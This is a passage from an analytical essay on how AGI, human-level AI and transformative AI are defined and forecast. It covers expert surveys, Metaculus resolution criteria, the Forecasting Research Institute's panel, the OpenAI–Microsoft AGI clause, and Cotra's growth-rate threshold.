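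When Adamczewski reran the original method, the probability of FAOL reached 20% in 2051, 50% in 2110 (2116 in the published result) and 80% in 2843. This flat curve helps explain why the 50% date for FAOL moves so much between survey rounds. The curve takes 59 years to rise from 20% to 50%, or about half a percentage point a year, while the HLMI curve makes the same rise in 16 years. At those rates, if everyone became 5 points more confident, the 50% date would move by less than three years for HLMI and by about ten for FAOL.

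Taking the mean of the years people name, instead of their probabilities, would be worse. In 2023, Grace and colleagues recorded "never" as 100 million years, and the mean answer for a 50% chance of FAOL was about 784,000 years. Fewer than one "never" per hundred answers is enough to produce that mean.

Averaging probabilities has the opposite weakness, because it barely distinguishes a very doubtful respondent from an extremely doubtful one. In Adamczewski's example, two people say 1% and 10%, so their mean is 5.5%. If the first person says 0.1% instead, the mean is still about 5%, but the geometric mean of the odds falls from 3.2% to 1.0%. He couldn't use the geometric mean on the survey because many of the fitted curves were at or very near 0% or 100%, and a single such value determines the result.

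Using the gamma distribution has little effect on the aggregate. The distribution has only two adjustable numbers, so it can match two of a respondent's points exactly but usually not all three. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski judged the fits extremely poor for more than 15% of the answers, and the aggregate hardly changed when he replaced them with curves that pass through all three points.

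That may seem surprising for FAOL, where the fitted curve has to supply the part of the forecast that fixed-years respondents didn't give. A gamma curve through their median answers, 2% within 20 years and 10% within 50, reaches 50% after about 160 years, while a lognormal curve, another common choice, reaches 50% after about 230. But the aggregate depends on the probability each person's curve gives around 2110, where the two curves differ by only about three percentage points (24% for the gamma and 21% for the lognormal).

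### Adamczewski's pooled date

Since the HLMI and FAOL questions should in principle get the same answer, Adamczewski treated them as two versions of one question and combined the answers. More people answered about HLMI, so he resampled the FAOL answers to give the two questions equal weight. He also took the median of the curves instead of the mean.

| Method | 20% date | 50% date | 80% date |
|---|---|---|---|
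| HLMI, mean of gamma curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, mean of gamma curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both pooled, median of flexible curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The pooled 50% date, 2073, falls between the other two, but the pooled 80% date is earlier than both. Pooling alone can't cause this, because a mean of the two curves would always lie between them. The 80% date is earlier because the median isn't affected by how late the most doubtful respondents' dates are, as in Chloe's case. Adamczewski has only moderate confidence that pooling is an improvement, and very low confidence that using the median is.

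He argues for pooling because readers will remember one number whatever the researchers publish, and publishing two lets people pick the one they prefer. He also points out that Grace and colleagues already pool the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities formats, which give quite different dates. But those formats are two ways of describing the same curve, while HLMI and FAOL are the same event only if respondents understood them that way. If respondents think an occupation is more than its tasks, 2073 is the average of forecasts for two different events and isn't a date for either. Pooling is easier to justify if the gap comes from careless reading or from the questions that precede FAOL.

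Adamczewski prefers to summarize the survey with a range rather than a single year. He recommends saying that experts think full automation is unlikely to be feasible by 2048 (20%) but probably will be by 2103 (80%). Even that range understates the disagreement. The middle half of respondents gave chances from 1% to 60% for 2048 and from 25% to 100% for 2103.

### The date that people quote

Adamczewski also looked at how other writers use the 2023 results. Of the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the paper, seven gave a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six of these gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. The sample is small, but the imbalance is striking because the paper's abstract contains both dates. A reader who sees only the HLMI date will think that researchers expect machines to outperform people at everything by 2047, but a randomly chosen group of the same researchers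 gave 2116 for what looks like the same achievement.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* gives the 2047 date and mentions the 69-year gap as a limitation of surveys. But it wrongly describes HLMI in Müller and Bostrom's older words, as machines that can do most human professions as well as a typical person. The researchers who gave 2047 were asked about every task. Under the older definition, the gap would be much less puzzling, because doing most professions adequately is easier than doing all of them better and more cheaply than people.

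## Definitions used in forecasting questions and contracts

Forecasting questions and contracts need resolution criteria, which are written conditions that determine whether and when something has happened. A third party must be able to check whether these conditions have been met, so that a forecasting site can score its users and the parties to a contract can know what they owe each other. A survey can leave parts of its definition vague because nobody has to score the answers.

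Conditions that are easy to check usually cover less than the idea they stand for. A third party can't easily verify that a machine is "as capable as a person", but can verify that it scored 90% on a published test. A machine may reach that score without the broader ability, or have the ability and miss the score. The forecasting site Metaculus uses lists of specific tests despite this limitation. The Forecasting Research Institute instead relies on a vote of experts, and OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly once relied on profits.

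### Metaculus's "weakly general AI"

Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, put the question to Metaculus users, and about 1,700 people had answered by October 2025. An older version of the page, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, gives four conditions:

1. The system reliably passes a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize.
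2. It scores at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, such as WinoGrande.
3. It reaches the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college admissions exam, using only images of the pages. Its training data may include no more than nine SAT exams.
4. It learns the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and the standard controls, and explores all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

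A single unified system has to meet all four conditions, so developers can't join a game-playing program to a separate exam solver. The system should be able to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem, for example, or describe its progress during the game. Metaculus considered every condition easy for a typical college-educated person and admitted that the list set a fairly low bar. The later name, "weakly general AI", describes such a system better than "Artificial General Intelligence" did.

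The question resolves when someone demonstrates such a system, or when its developers make a "confident credible statement" that it meets the conditions. If people dispute the claim, the question's author and two AI experts of his choice vote on it. The official date is the day the system's capabilities first became public, even if the ruling comes later.

The question was still unresolved on 26 July 2026, when Metaculus's list of AGI questions showed a forecast for it. The page doesn't show which conditions machines have met, but published results give some evidence of this.

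Whether any machine has met the Turing test condition depends on who the judges must be. GPT-4.5 passed Jones and Bergen's test, in which the judges were students and paid online participants. Metaculus's administrators interpret the condition as an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges, partly because Loebner judges had asked chatbots Winograd schemas. Under that interpretation, neither GPT-4.5's result nor the longer Finnish test meets the condition. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that this is the hardest of the four conditions because it is the only one in which somebody tries to make the machine fail.

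GPT-4 scored just under 90% on WinoGrande, and much more capable models released since would probably pass. Another system had reached 90% on the original schemas two months before the question opened, which may be why the condition requires a "robust" version.

The SAT mathematics should be easy for current models, given that LLMs have achieved gold-medal results in academic olympiads. Compliance with the limit on training data is much harder to confirm, because developers train on a large part of the web, where old exams are easy to find, and rarely publish a full list of what they used. Outsiders may therefore be unable to tell whether a model qualifies, even if it answers every problem correctly.

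The Montezuma's Revenge condition is also unconfirmed. GPT-6 Astra learned the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3, usually in fewer moves than people, which suggests that it could learn this one. Those games are turn-based, though, whereas Montezuma's Revenge requires well-timed jumps, and a large model may respond too slowly. But the condition limits hours of play, not reading, so a model that had read guides to the game would have a head start.

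The requirement for a unified system now looks easier to meet than in 2020, because a single model can explain an answer and describe a picture. Judges might still have to decide whether a model counts as one system if it plays through software that manages its memory, as Astra did.

### The stricter "general AI" question

Metaculus opened a harder version in August 2020. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on a play-money prediction market, lists its conditions, which only "at least some humans" need to be able to meet:

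1. The system passes a two-hour Turing test in which participants can exchange text, images and audio, and judges have instructions to ask difficult questions and expose the machine.
2. Given suitable robotic hardware and readable instructions, it assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent.
3. It answers at least 75% of questions correctly in every subject of a large question-and-answer dataset by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, and averages 90% across subjects.
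4. It solves at least 90% of the interview-level programming problems in a benchmark called APPS, with one answer per problem and not the best of several.

This system must be unified too. The question can resolve through a demonstration, a credible statement by the developers, or a vote by the author and two experts. It was also still open in July 2026.

The published Turing tests fall well short of the first condition, since even the long Finnish one used only text and let the judges choose their own questions. A single well-designed demonstration would be enough to meet it. The robot condition looks at least as difficult. Robots have opened unfamiliar drawers and prepared coffee, but no robot appears to have built the car, which requires handling small parts in the right order for a long time.

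The two written conditions are probably within reach, given how well the best models do on expert science questions and long software tasks. But a system could average 95% and still fail the third condition by scoring 74% in one subject. It could also fail because of mistakes in the answer key. If 30% of the official answers in one subject were wrong, a system that got every question right would score only 70% there.

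A machine could also meet all four conditions and still lack important abilities. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* raises the case of a model that can't develop new capabilities for itself. Traders put a 76% chance on the question being too weak, but the figure means little because only seven people traded and the market's creator will decide the result. The concern is still reasonable, since none of the conditions tests long-term memory, for example.

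### How the forecasts have moved

These are the median dates on Metaculus at different times:

| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | – | April 2030 |
| July 2025 | May 2027 | – |
| 31 August 2025 | April 2027 | – |
| 30 October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| February 2026 | – | 2033 |
| 26 July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |

The February 2025 figure comes from a stored copy of Metaculus's *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) and may be from slightly before that month. The February 2026 figure comes from 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, and the latest row comes from Metaculus's list of AGI questions.

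The median forecast on Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) put weakly general AI about 22 months away in July 2025 and 25 months away a year later, despite rapid progress in AI. This doesn't necessarily mean that forecasters had become more pessimistic, because ruling out dates that have already passed also moves the median later. In July 2025, the forecast gave a 25% chance of the question resolving by the end of December 2025 and a 75% chance by May 2030. Drawing straight lines between those points and the median puts about 36% of the probability before 26 July 2026. Removing that 36%, because the question was still open, and changing nothing else would move the median to mid-2029, which is later than the actual new median of August 2028.

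The forecast date for general AI moved three years later during 2025, either because forecasters changed their minds or because the group changed, as about 300 more people had joined by October. The passage of time can't explain the move, because the February forecast gave only a 25% chance before October 2026, and very little of that probability could have been ruled out by October 2025. Both explanations are also consistent with the much larger long-term fall from a median of 50 years, which 80,000 Hours describes.

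Metaculus forecasts have a good record on near-term politics and economics, according to 80,000 Hours. That record is only weak evidence about AGI forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that the field has no resolved forecasts to show how accurate its forecasters are.

### Missing items, old tests and fine print

A question that lists several conditions resolves only when one system meets all of them. Suppose each of four conditions has an 80% chance of being met by 2030. If the chances are independent, the chance of meeting all four is only about 41%. Progress in AI tends to help with several conditions at once, so the real figure would be higher, but it could never exceed the chance of meeting the least likely condition. A forecaster may therefore give a late date because they expect slow progress in robotics, or because they doubt anyone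 will test a system on an old video game under the question's rules.

Old tests make this worse because developers have little reason to publish scores on a benchmark their models have outgrown, so a system may be able to meet a condition for years before anyone shows it. The meaning of a test can also change, as happened with Winograd schemas once language models could solve them. Metaculus could replace the outdated items, but it would then score early forecasters on a question they never answered.

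Forecasters may also ignore the conditions and give a date for AGI as they imagine it, though nobody knows how many do. In October 2025, Metaculus users could vote on "key factors" that might affect the date of weakly general AI. On the page by Anthony, the two factors with the most votes were a Chinese war over Taiwan, with 27, and an AI becoming a student at an arts university in Vienna, with 22. These votes are weak evidence, since at least one of the factors is a joke, but neither factor concerns the question's conditions, such as Winograd schemas and Atari games.

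Readers can make the same mistake. 80,000 Hours reports the forecast for the stricter question as a 50% chance of "AGI" by 2033 and refers readers to Metaculus for the four conditions. Anyone who doesn't look them up won't learn that the date depends partly on when a machine can assemble a model car.

Metaculus could test how closely forecasters read the conditions by asking a separate question about each one. A consistent forecaster cannot give all four conditions together a higher probability than the hardest one alone. If the same people predicted an earlier date for the full question than for the robot condition, they must be ignoring some of the conditions.

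### Resolution by expert agreement

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts of when more than half of a panel will agree that AGI exists. The panel was made up of AI experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record in earlier forecasting tournaments. In April and May 2026, the panelists estimated the probability that a majority of them will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the year they expected this if it does happen.

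The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labor.

The median expert gave an 80% chance of majority agreement before 2100. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

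People who quote these dates can easily leave out the "if". If the chance of agreement is 80%, and half of that falls by 2050, the overall chance by 2050 is about 40%. By the same rough arithmetic, the overall chance doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s. The definition is also hard to quote, because a footnote to the article describes a system that outperforms "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". That standard requires the machine to beat better performers, and it doesn't mention cost.

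A vote has advantages over a list of tests. Panelists can consider any evidence, including tests not yet devised, and can reject a system that was merely trained to pass a particular test. The definition is also much closer to the idea of human-level work than a test based on a video game is.

One drawback is that forecasters have to predict other people's opinions. Someone who expects AGI in 2035, but thinks most panelists will take five years to accept it, should answer 2040. The institute also plans to run the panel only until 2028, so a vote in 2050 would need a new group, with its own standards.

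Answers to questions about votes are also easy to misreport. In an earlier round, the institute asked what share of panelists would eventually say that reality most resembled a scenario of rapid progress. The average expert answered 23%, and the institute first reported this as a 23% probability of the scenario. It corrected the wording after critics pointed out that a predicted share of votes isn't a probability.

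The experts' date of 2050 is about 18 years later than Metaculus's date for general AI, even though the institute's definition doesn't require a robot. Part of the gap could arise because the institute's definition requires excellence in every non-physical occupation, while Metaculus asks for four demonstrations. The choice of forecasters could explain the rest. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often disagree widely even when they share a definition. Asking one group both questions would show how much of the gap comes from the definitions and how much from the choice of forecasters.

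### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

In 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). Microsoft's commercial rights to the technology would end if OpenAI achieved AGI, but the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter was too vague to settle a dispute over billions of dollars. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI alone could decide whether it had reached AGI until October 2025, and Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early.

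A 2023 agreement reportedly made OpenAI's definition of AGI harder to meet. According to details obtained by The Information in December 2024 and recounted by Willison, OpenAI would reach AGI only once its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this threshold as an addition to the charter's definition, so a narrow but very profitable product would not have qualified.

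Profits are easier to check than general ability, but the reported wording concerned the ability to generate profits, which somebody would still have to judge. Profits also depend on competition. If three companies had equally capable systems and kept cutting their prices, the systems might do most of the world's work without earning any of the companies $100 billion.

In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue until the panel verified AGI. Its rights to confidential research methods would end at that point or after 2030, whichever came first, but it would keep its rights to models and products through 2032 even if OpenAI reached AGI. The announcement did not name the panelists or the standard they would apply. The Decoder found it ironic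 that so much money depended on AGI, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called "not a super useful term" that August. In February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft confirmed in a joint statement (OpenAI, 2026) that the contract's definition and process had not changed.

Two months later the companies removed the clause. Under terms Microsoft (2026) announced on 27 April, OpenAI will pay Microsoft a share of revenue through 2030, up to a cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft keeps its license to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but it is no longer exclusive. The announcement doesn't mention AGI, but the Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026) reports that the companies scrapped the clause. It quotes a person familiar with Microsoft's position who said the company "gave up exclusivity in return for certainty". Exame's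 *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) adds that the deal no longer includes a panel or requires OpenAI to announce that it has reached AGI.

These are the latest terms the companies have published. They use calendar dates in place of an earlier definition that was hard to check, but the dates have no connection to what OpenAI's systems can do.

### The desk-work system

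These definitions give the desk-work system different verdicts:

| Definition | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | Uncertain | It passes a short chat, but may fail with informed judges or at Montezuma's Revenge |
| Metaculus, general AI | No | It can't assemble the model car |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Uncertain | It beats the median worker, but perhaps not one at the 90th percentile |
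| OpenAI and Microsoft, 2023 terms as reported | Probably not | With few customers, it would be hard to show that it could earn $100 billion |
| OpenAI and Microsoft, 2026 terms | None needed | Payments and rights no longer depend on AGI |

The system could also fail to meet the institute's definition because the definition applies to every occupation separately. The system beats the median worker at 95% of desk tasks overall, but it could do so at 99% of the tasks in accounting and only 70% in some smaller profession.

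An improvement to the system could change whether it meets one definition without affecting the others. If its developers raised its work in accounting and every other desk job from the level of a median worker to that of an excellent one, it could satisfy the institute's panel but would still fail Metaculus's stricter question. If they instead taught it to play Montezuma's Revenge, it might become "weakly general" without improving at office work.

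## Transformative AI as a definition by consequences

A machine qualifies as transformative AI (TAI) through its effect on society, not through the tests it passes or the work it can do.

### Karnofsky's definition

In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) defined TAI as AI that sets off a change in society at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He was helping Open Philanthropy decide what to fund. The organisation compared causes by how many people they affected and how deeply, and wanted to consider extreme outcomes even if they were unlikely. Karnofsky therefore began with the most significant developments in history and asked whether AI could match them.

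He thought it could, because both revolutions seem to have come largely from technologies and ideas that people discovered using their intelligence. This comparison doesn't depend on whether a machine has human-like consciousness or emotions, so he left those questions out of the definition.

He had two further reasons for including machines that lack many human abilities. Such a machine could still speed up research in a few important sciences, for example, and so bring benefits and risks worth preparing for. He also put the chance of TAI within 20 years at 10% or more, partly because he saw many routes to it, including some that don't require reproducing most of what the brain does. He thought anything that met Müller and Bostrom's definition of HLMI would probably also be TAI, but that some TAI would not meet that definition.

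Karnofsky admitted that the short definition leaves a lot to judgment, so he added a longer one. AI is transformative if it fits at least one of these descriptions:

- AI systems could do everything that human scientists do, without help, in developing another technology that people eventually credit as the main driver of such a transition.
- AI systems could do the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or over half of its wages, without help and at roughly the cost of employing people.
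- A technology that is itself a form of AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, becomes the main driver of such a transition.

The description about jobs defines transformative AI by ability and cost, so a system could meet it on the day its developers finished it, before it had changed anything. Karnofsky acknowledged that the short definition and the longer one don't strictly imply each other, though he expected anything that met the longer one to meet the short one too. He also tied the description to the jobs and wages of 2016, which avoids the problem that automation lowers the price of the work it takes over.

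### How large a change counts

Muehlhauser writes in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* that most readers took the definition to mean something much smaller than Open Philanthropy intended. He blames talk of a "4th industrial revolution", which usually refers to a more modest change. To show the intended scale, he charted six measures of human power and well-being across recorded history. On these measures, the change after the first industrial revolution was much larger than those around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution, the two world wars or the later "industrial revolutions".

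Others have changed the definition when citing it. The *ETAI White Paper* (2024), on the economics of TAI, credits Karnofsky with a version in which the transition happens "over a much shorter time period" than earlier transitions. His own wording doesn't require this, so a transition that took 150 years would satisfy it.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI*, tried to sort out these differences. They found that some writers used "transformative" for changes like those electricity brought, and others only for changes on the scale of the agricultural revolution. They proposed judging a change by three properties:

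- **Irreversibility.** People can't practically go back. This can happen through lock-in, when a technology becomes so widespread that switching to another is extremely difficult. The QWERTY keyboard dates from 1878 and is still standard, although many people think better layouts exist.
- **Generality.** The change affects many parts of life. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone later called this breadth.
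- **Extremity.** The change is very large for the time it takes.

They treat irreversibility as essential to any transformation. It can't be enough by itself, since nobody would call the QWERTY layout a transformation of society, so they also require the change to affect an important part of society. Their first version had two levels of transformation, and the final one has three:

| Level | How broad and extreme | Historical example |
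|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative AI | Practically irreversible change, mainly in one domain | Nuclear weapons, which changed warfare |
| Transformative AI | Practically irreversible change in most important aspects of life | Electricity and the internal combustion engine |
| Radically transformative AI | The same breadth, and extreme enough to cause radical changes in measures of human progress | Steam power in the industrial revolution, or the domestication of plants in the agricultural revolution |

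The examples for radically transformative AI are the least certain. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone suggest steam power but note that scholars disagree about how much it mattered by itself. Clusters of technologies seem to have driven both the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and AI may also be a cluster, since it includes language processing, computer vision and robotics.

This scheme makes comparisons clearer, but its terms conflict with Karnofsky's. It uses "radically transformative AI" for what he calls "transformative AI", and "transformative AI" for AI with an impact on the scale of electricity's. Two forecasters who both predict TAI by 2035 may therefore be predicting very different things.

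Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also define each level by a technology's potential to cause the change, because nobody can be certain of its effects in advance. They suggested that the AI of their time could already be narrowly transformative if governments used it widely for surveillance or in swarms of armed drones. Under this definition, people can classify a technology early, but only by predicting its effects.

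### The growth-rate threshold

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, wrote a long forecast of TAI and gave the definition a number. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors. Part 1*, defined TAI as software with at least as profound an impact on the world's trajectory as the Industrial Revolution had. She turned that into a rate of economic growth as follows:

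1. The world economy grew by about 0.1% a year before 1700 and about 1% a year after 1850, so growth became roughly ten times faster.
2. By analogy, TAI would make today's growth ten times faster.
3. The world economy now grows by about 2% to 3% a year, so the threshold is 20% to 30%.

The threshold assumes that people use the software everywhere it would be profitable to do so.

An economy that grows at an annual rate g doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years. At 3%, that is 0.693 / 0.0296, or about 23 years. At 30%, it is 0.693 / 0.262, or about 2.6 years.

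| Annual growth | Years to double | Growth over 12 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (before 1700) | 693 | 1% |
| 1% (after 1850) | 70 | 13% |
| 3% (today) | 23 | 43% |
| 20% (lower threshold) | 3.8 | About 9 times as large |
| 30% (upper threshold) | 2.6 | About 23 times as large |

A child who started school in an economy growing at 30% would leave, 12 years later, in one about 23 times the size.

There is an economic argument that growth could speed up this much. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews models in which machines can do essentially all work, and finds that fully automating production would dramatically raise the growth rate. Today, companies need people to run their machines, so the slow growth of the workforce limits how fast production can grow. Workers would no longer be the limit if machines could do everything, including building more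 machines. If machines could double their number every 2.6 years, the economy could grow by about 30% a year, as long as people kept reinvesting what the machines produced and raw materials didn't run out.

### The virtual professional

The growth threshold defines the event, but it doesn't indicate how hard the software would be to build. To estimate that, Cotra needed to imagine a particular kind of machine. She used a "virtual professional", roughly a program that could do the work an educated person can do remotely by computer. The forecast then has five steps:

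1. Estimate how much computation it would take to train such a model, using biological quantities such as the computing power of the human brain.
2. Estimate how quickly better algorithms will reduce that amount.
3. Estimate how quickly the price of computation will fall.
4. Estimate how much developers will be willing to spend.
5. Find the year in which training the model becomes affordable.

The median result was 2052, with a range from 2036 to 2100. Developers would still have to build and train the model after it became affordable.

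None of these steps involves the world economy. Cotra had to assume that a virtual professional, once in use, would make growth ten times faster. Her forecast could therefore be wrong about TAI even if it correctly predicted when a virtual professional would arrive, for instance if a shortage of physical labor held growth back.

*Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) had to make a similar substitution. It defined TAI as AI that transforms society by replacing people in at least half of economically useful work, while noting that researchers had not agreed on a threshold. But its survey of attendees at three AI conferences in 2018 did not mention TAI and instead asked when AI systems would be able to do a given share of paid tasks at least as well as a typical person.

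The median respondent gave a 50% chance that AI systems could together do half of those tasks within 10 years, 90% of them within 25 years and 99% within 50. The date for "transformative AI" could therefore be 2028 or 2068, depending on what share of the tasks AI must be able to do to count as transformative. These forecasts are about when AI could do the tasks, not when it would replace people.

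### How Cotra's dates have changed

Cotra later recalled that her own median was also about 2050 when she finished the 2020 forecast. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) gave TAI a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. *Ajeya Cotra*, a page about her in an archive of the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives her new central estimate as 2040.

One of her main reasons for this ten-year shift was a lower bar for what counts as transformative, so the shift doesn't only reflect faster progress. In another essay that year, *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, Cotra (2022) described TAI as AI that could bring about a "qualitatively different future" through an explosion in research and development, without specifying a growth rate.

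Cotra has since given still earlier dates, with a 25% chance by 2028 and 50% by 2031 or 2032, but for a milestone substantially weaker than the TAI of her 2020 forecast. Comparing the three sets of dates directly would therefore exaggerate how much her expectations have changed.

Some of the change comes from correcting the original forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that Cotra was close on the price of computation and on developers' willingness to spend, but that her estimate of algorithmic progress was far too low, at 30% a year when the actual rate was about 200%. She had warned that she had spent less time on this part than on any other.

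An error of that size matters a lot because progress compounds. Suppose a model costs 1,000 times as much to train as developers will pay, and only better algorithms can close the gap. That would take about 26 years if efficiency improves by 30% a year, but a little over six if it improves by 200% a year, or triples annually.

In January 2026, Cotra published forecasts for the end of that year on the blog Planned Obsolescence. They covered METR's time horizon, a combined index of benchmark scores and the revenue of three AI companies, but not economic growth. Her more extreme milestones were also about ability. She gave a 5% chance to an AI that outperforms the leading expert in every field at similar speed and cost, and 2.5% to AI systems that could survive and multiply if all humans died. About a month later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) on the same blog, she said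 her forecasts for software engineering already felt much too conservative.

Different measures make sense for a one-year forecast, since ability can improve a lot in a year without visibly affecting world output. But in an interview with Wiblin, Cotra saw "a pretty good chance" that by 2050 the world will differ from today's as much as today's differs from the world of hunter-gatherers.

### Objections

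A common complaint about TAI is that nobody can confirm it until after it has happened. Suppose annual growth in 1750 had reached 0.2%, partway through a rise from 0.1% to 1%. World output would have risen by 2% over the next decade instead of 1%, and even with modern statistics, a few bad harvests could have hidden the difference. Annual growth of 30% would be far easier to see, but it might still take a few years to tell whether it would last.

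Economists date recessions after they have begun, and "recession" is still a useful term. A definition of transformative AI that can only be applied afterwards can likewise be used to score forecasts, but it doesn't help a government that wants a warning. The timing is even harder to identify because, as Muehlhauser explains, Open Philanthropy's forecast was about when an impact on this scale might be more or less locked in, which could be well before the impact itself. Even once the impact was visible, people would have to agree that AI had caused it, and they still disagree about the effects of steam power.

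A transformation could also fail to show up in output figures. An AI-run surveillance system that made a dictatorship impossible to overthrow would permanently change people's lives but might not raise growth. A catastrophe caused by AI would reduce output, so by the growth rate alone it would look like the opposite of TAI. A free AI medical assistant would add little to measured output even if it saved many lives.

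Cotra uses the growth rate as a proxy for profound impact. Adding other measures, as Muehlhauser does with his six, would catch more kinds of transformation. But the measures can conflict. If a world has ten times the income and much less political freedom, someone has to decide whether it has gone through one transformation or two, and whether the loss of freedom should be classed as a disaster instead.

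Policy and adoption also complicate a definition by consequences. Two countries could have identical machines, but only the one that allowed companies to use them would be transformed. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* therefore separates the date a capability exists from the dates when people deploy it and when society changes.

The delay between capability and widespread use could be short or very long. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives a 25% chance that it will be less than three years and a 50% chance that it will be less than ten. Personal computers took about 20 years to reach most jobs after becoming invaluable for them. Regulation could lengthen the delay. A commenter on *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* predicts that people will try to regulate AI, and argues that rules on manufacturing particular technologies have probably lasted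 longer than Covid-19 restrictions did.

Cotra's assumption that people use the software wherever it would be profitable is meant to deal with this objection by removing slow adoption from the definition. But statisticians can then no longer look up the growth rate, because nobody can observe how fast the economy would grow if every company adopted a product. The law also affects what is profitable, and the definition doesn't specify which laws to assume.

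People can agree on the statistics and still disagree about what growth would be "comparable to the industrial revolution". Growth rose from 0.1% to 1%. Cotra read this as a tenfold increase, which gives a threshold of 30% from a starting rate of 3%. It was also an increase of 0.9 percentage points, which gives a threshold of only 3.9%. At that rate the economy would double in 18 years instead of 23, which few people would call a revolution. The tenfold reading is therefore closer to what Open Philanthropy meant, but the phrase doesn't require it. A forecaster can avoid the dispute by stating the threshold as a number, as Cotra did.

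### Growth and revenue in 2025 and 2026

If a transition on Cotra's scale had begun, world growth would be rising well above its usual range, but it is still roughly 3% a year. A key sign of Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's plain "transformative AI" would be a pervasive increase in productivity, and there is little evidence of that either. Critics of the claim that AGI has arrived cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. Raising growth from 3% to 30% would take 27 points a year, so AI would fall well short of Cotra's threshold even if the estimate were too low by a factor of 100.

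AI companies' revenue is growing much faster. Cotra's January post put the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at $30.5 billion in December 2025, and her median forecast for December 2026 was $110 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic alone may already have passed that. Anthropic's revenue run rate had topped $65 billion by the end of July, according to *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (Reuters, August 2026). OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion, according to *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Axios, September 2026). Both reports rely on unnamed sources, and the companies may not count revenue in the same way.

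Even $135 billion is only about 0.1% of a world economy of more than $100 trillion, so growth figures unsurprisingly show little effect. But if the total quadrupled every year, it would pass a tenth of today's world output in a little over three years. Revenue can't grow that fast for long, and a company's revenue isn't the same as what its product adds to the economy. Still, the calculation shows why ordinary growth in 2026 is weak evidence against a transformation in the early 2030s, though it is much better evidence that none has happened yet.

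Planners who want earlier signs have to use measures of ability instead. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests that they reconsider long timelines if AI systems complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, or if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. Either could happen before growth changes.

### The desk-work system

The desk-work system is not TAI under Karnofsky's short definition because few firms use it, but it might be under his longer one. Suppose that desk jobs make up 40% of the world's full-time jobs and pay twice as much as other jobs on average. They then account for 57% of the world's wages, and the 95% of desk tasks that the system does well account for about 54%. The system can't do most of the world's jobs, but Karnofsky also accepts a system that can do the tasks behind more than half of the wages,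 so it would qualify if nobody had to check its work.

Under Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's definitions, the lack of customers doesn't matter either, because they require only the potential to transform society. Cheap and competent desk work could plausibly change most aspects of life as much as electricity did, and companies that had reorganised around it would find it hard to go back.

The system would probably not meet Cotra's growth threshold, even if every firm that could profit from it used it. Suppose adoption doubled world output over ten years, on top of the usual growth of 3%. Total growth would be about 10% a year, half of the lower threshold, and would fall back once adoption was complete. To keep growth above 20%, the system would have to keep raising output, for example by designing robots to do the manual work it can't do.

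## How transformative AI and human-level AI come apart

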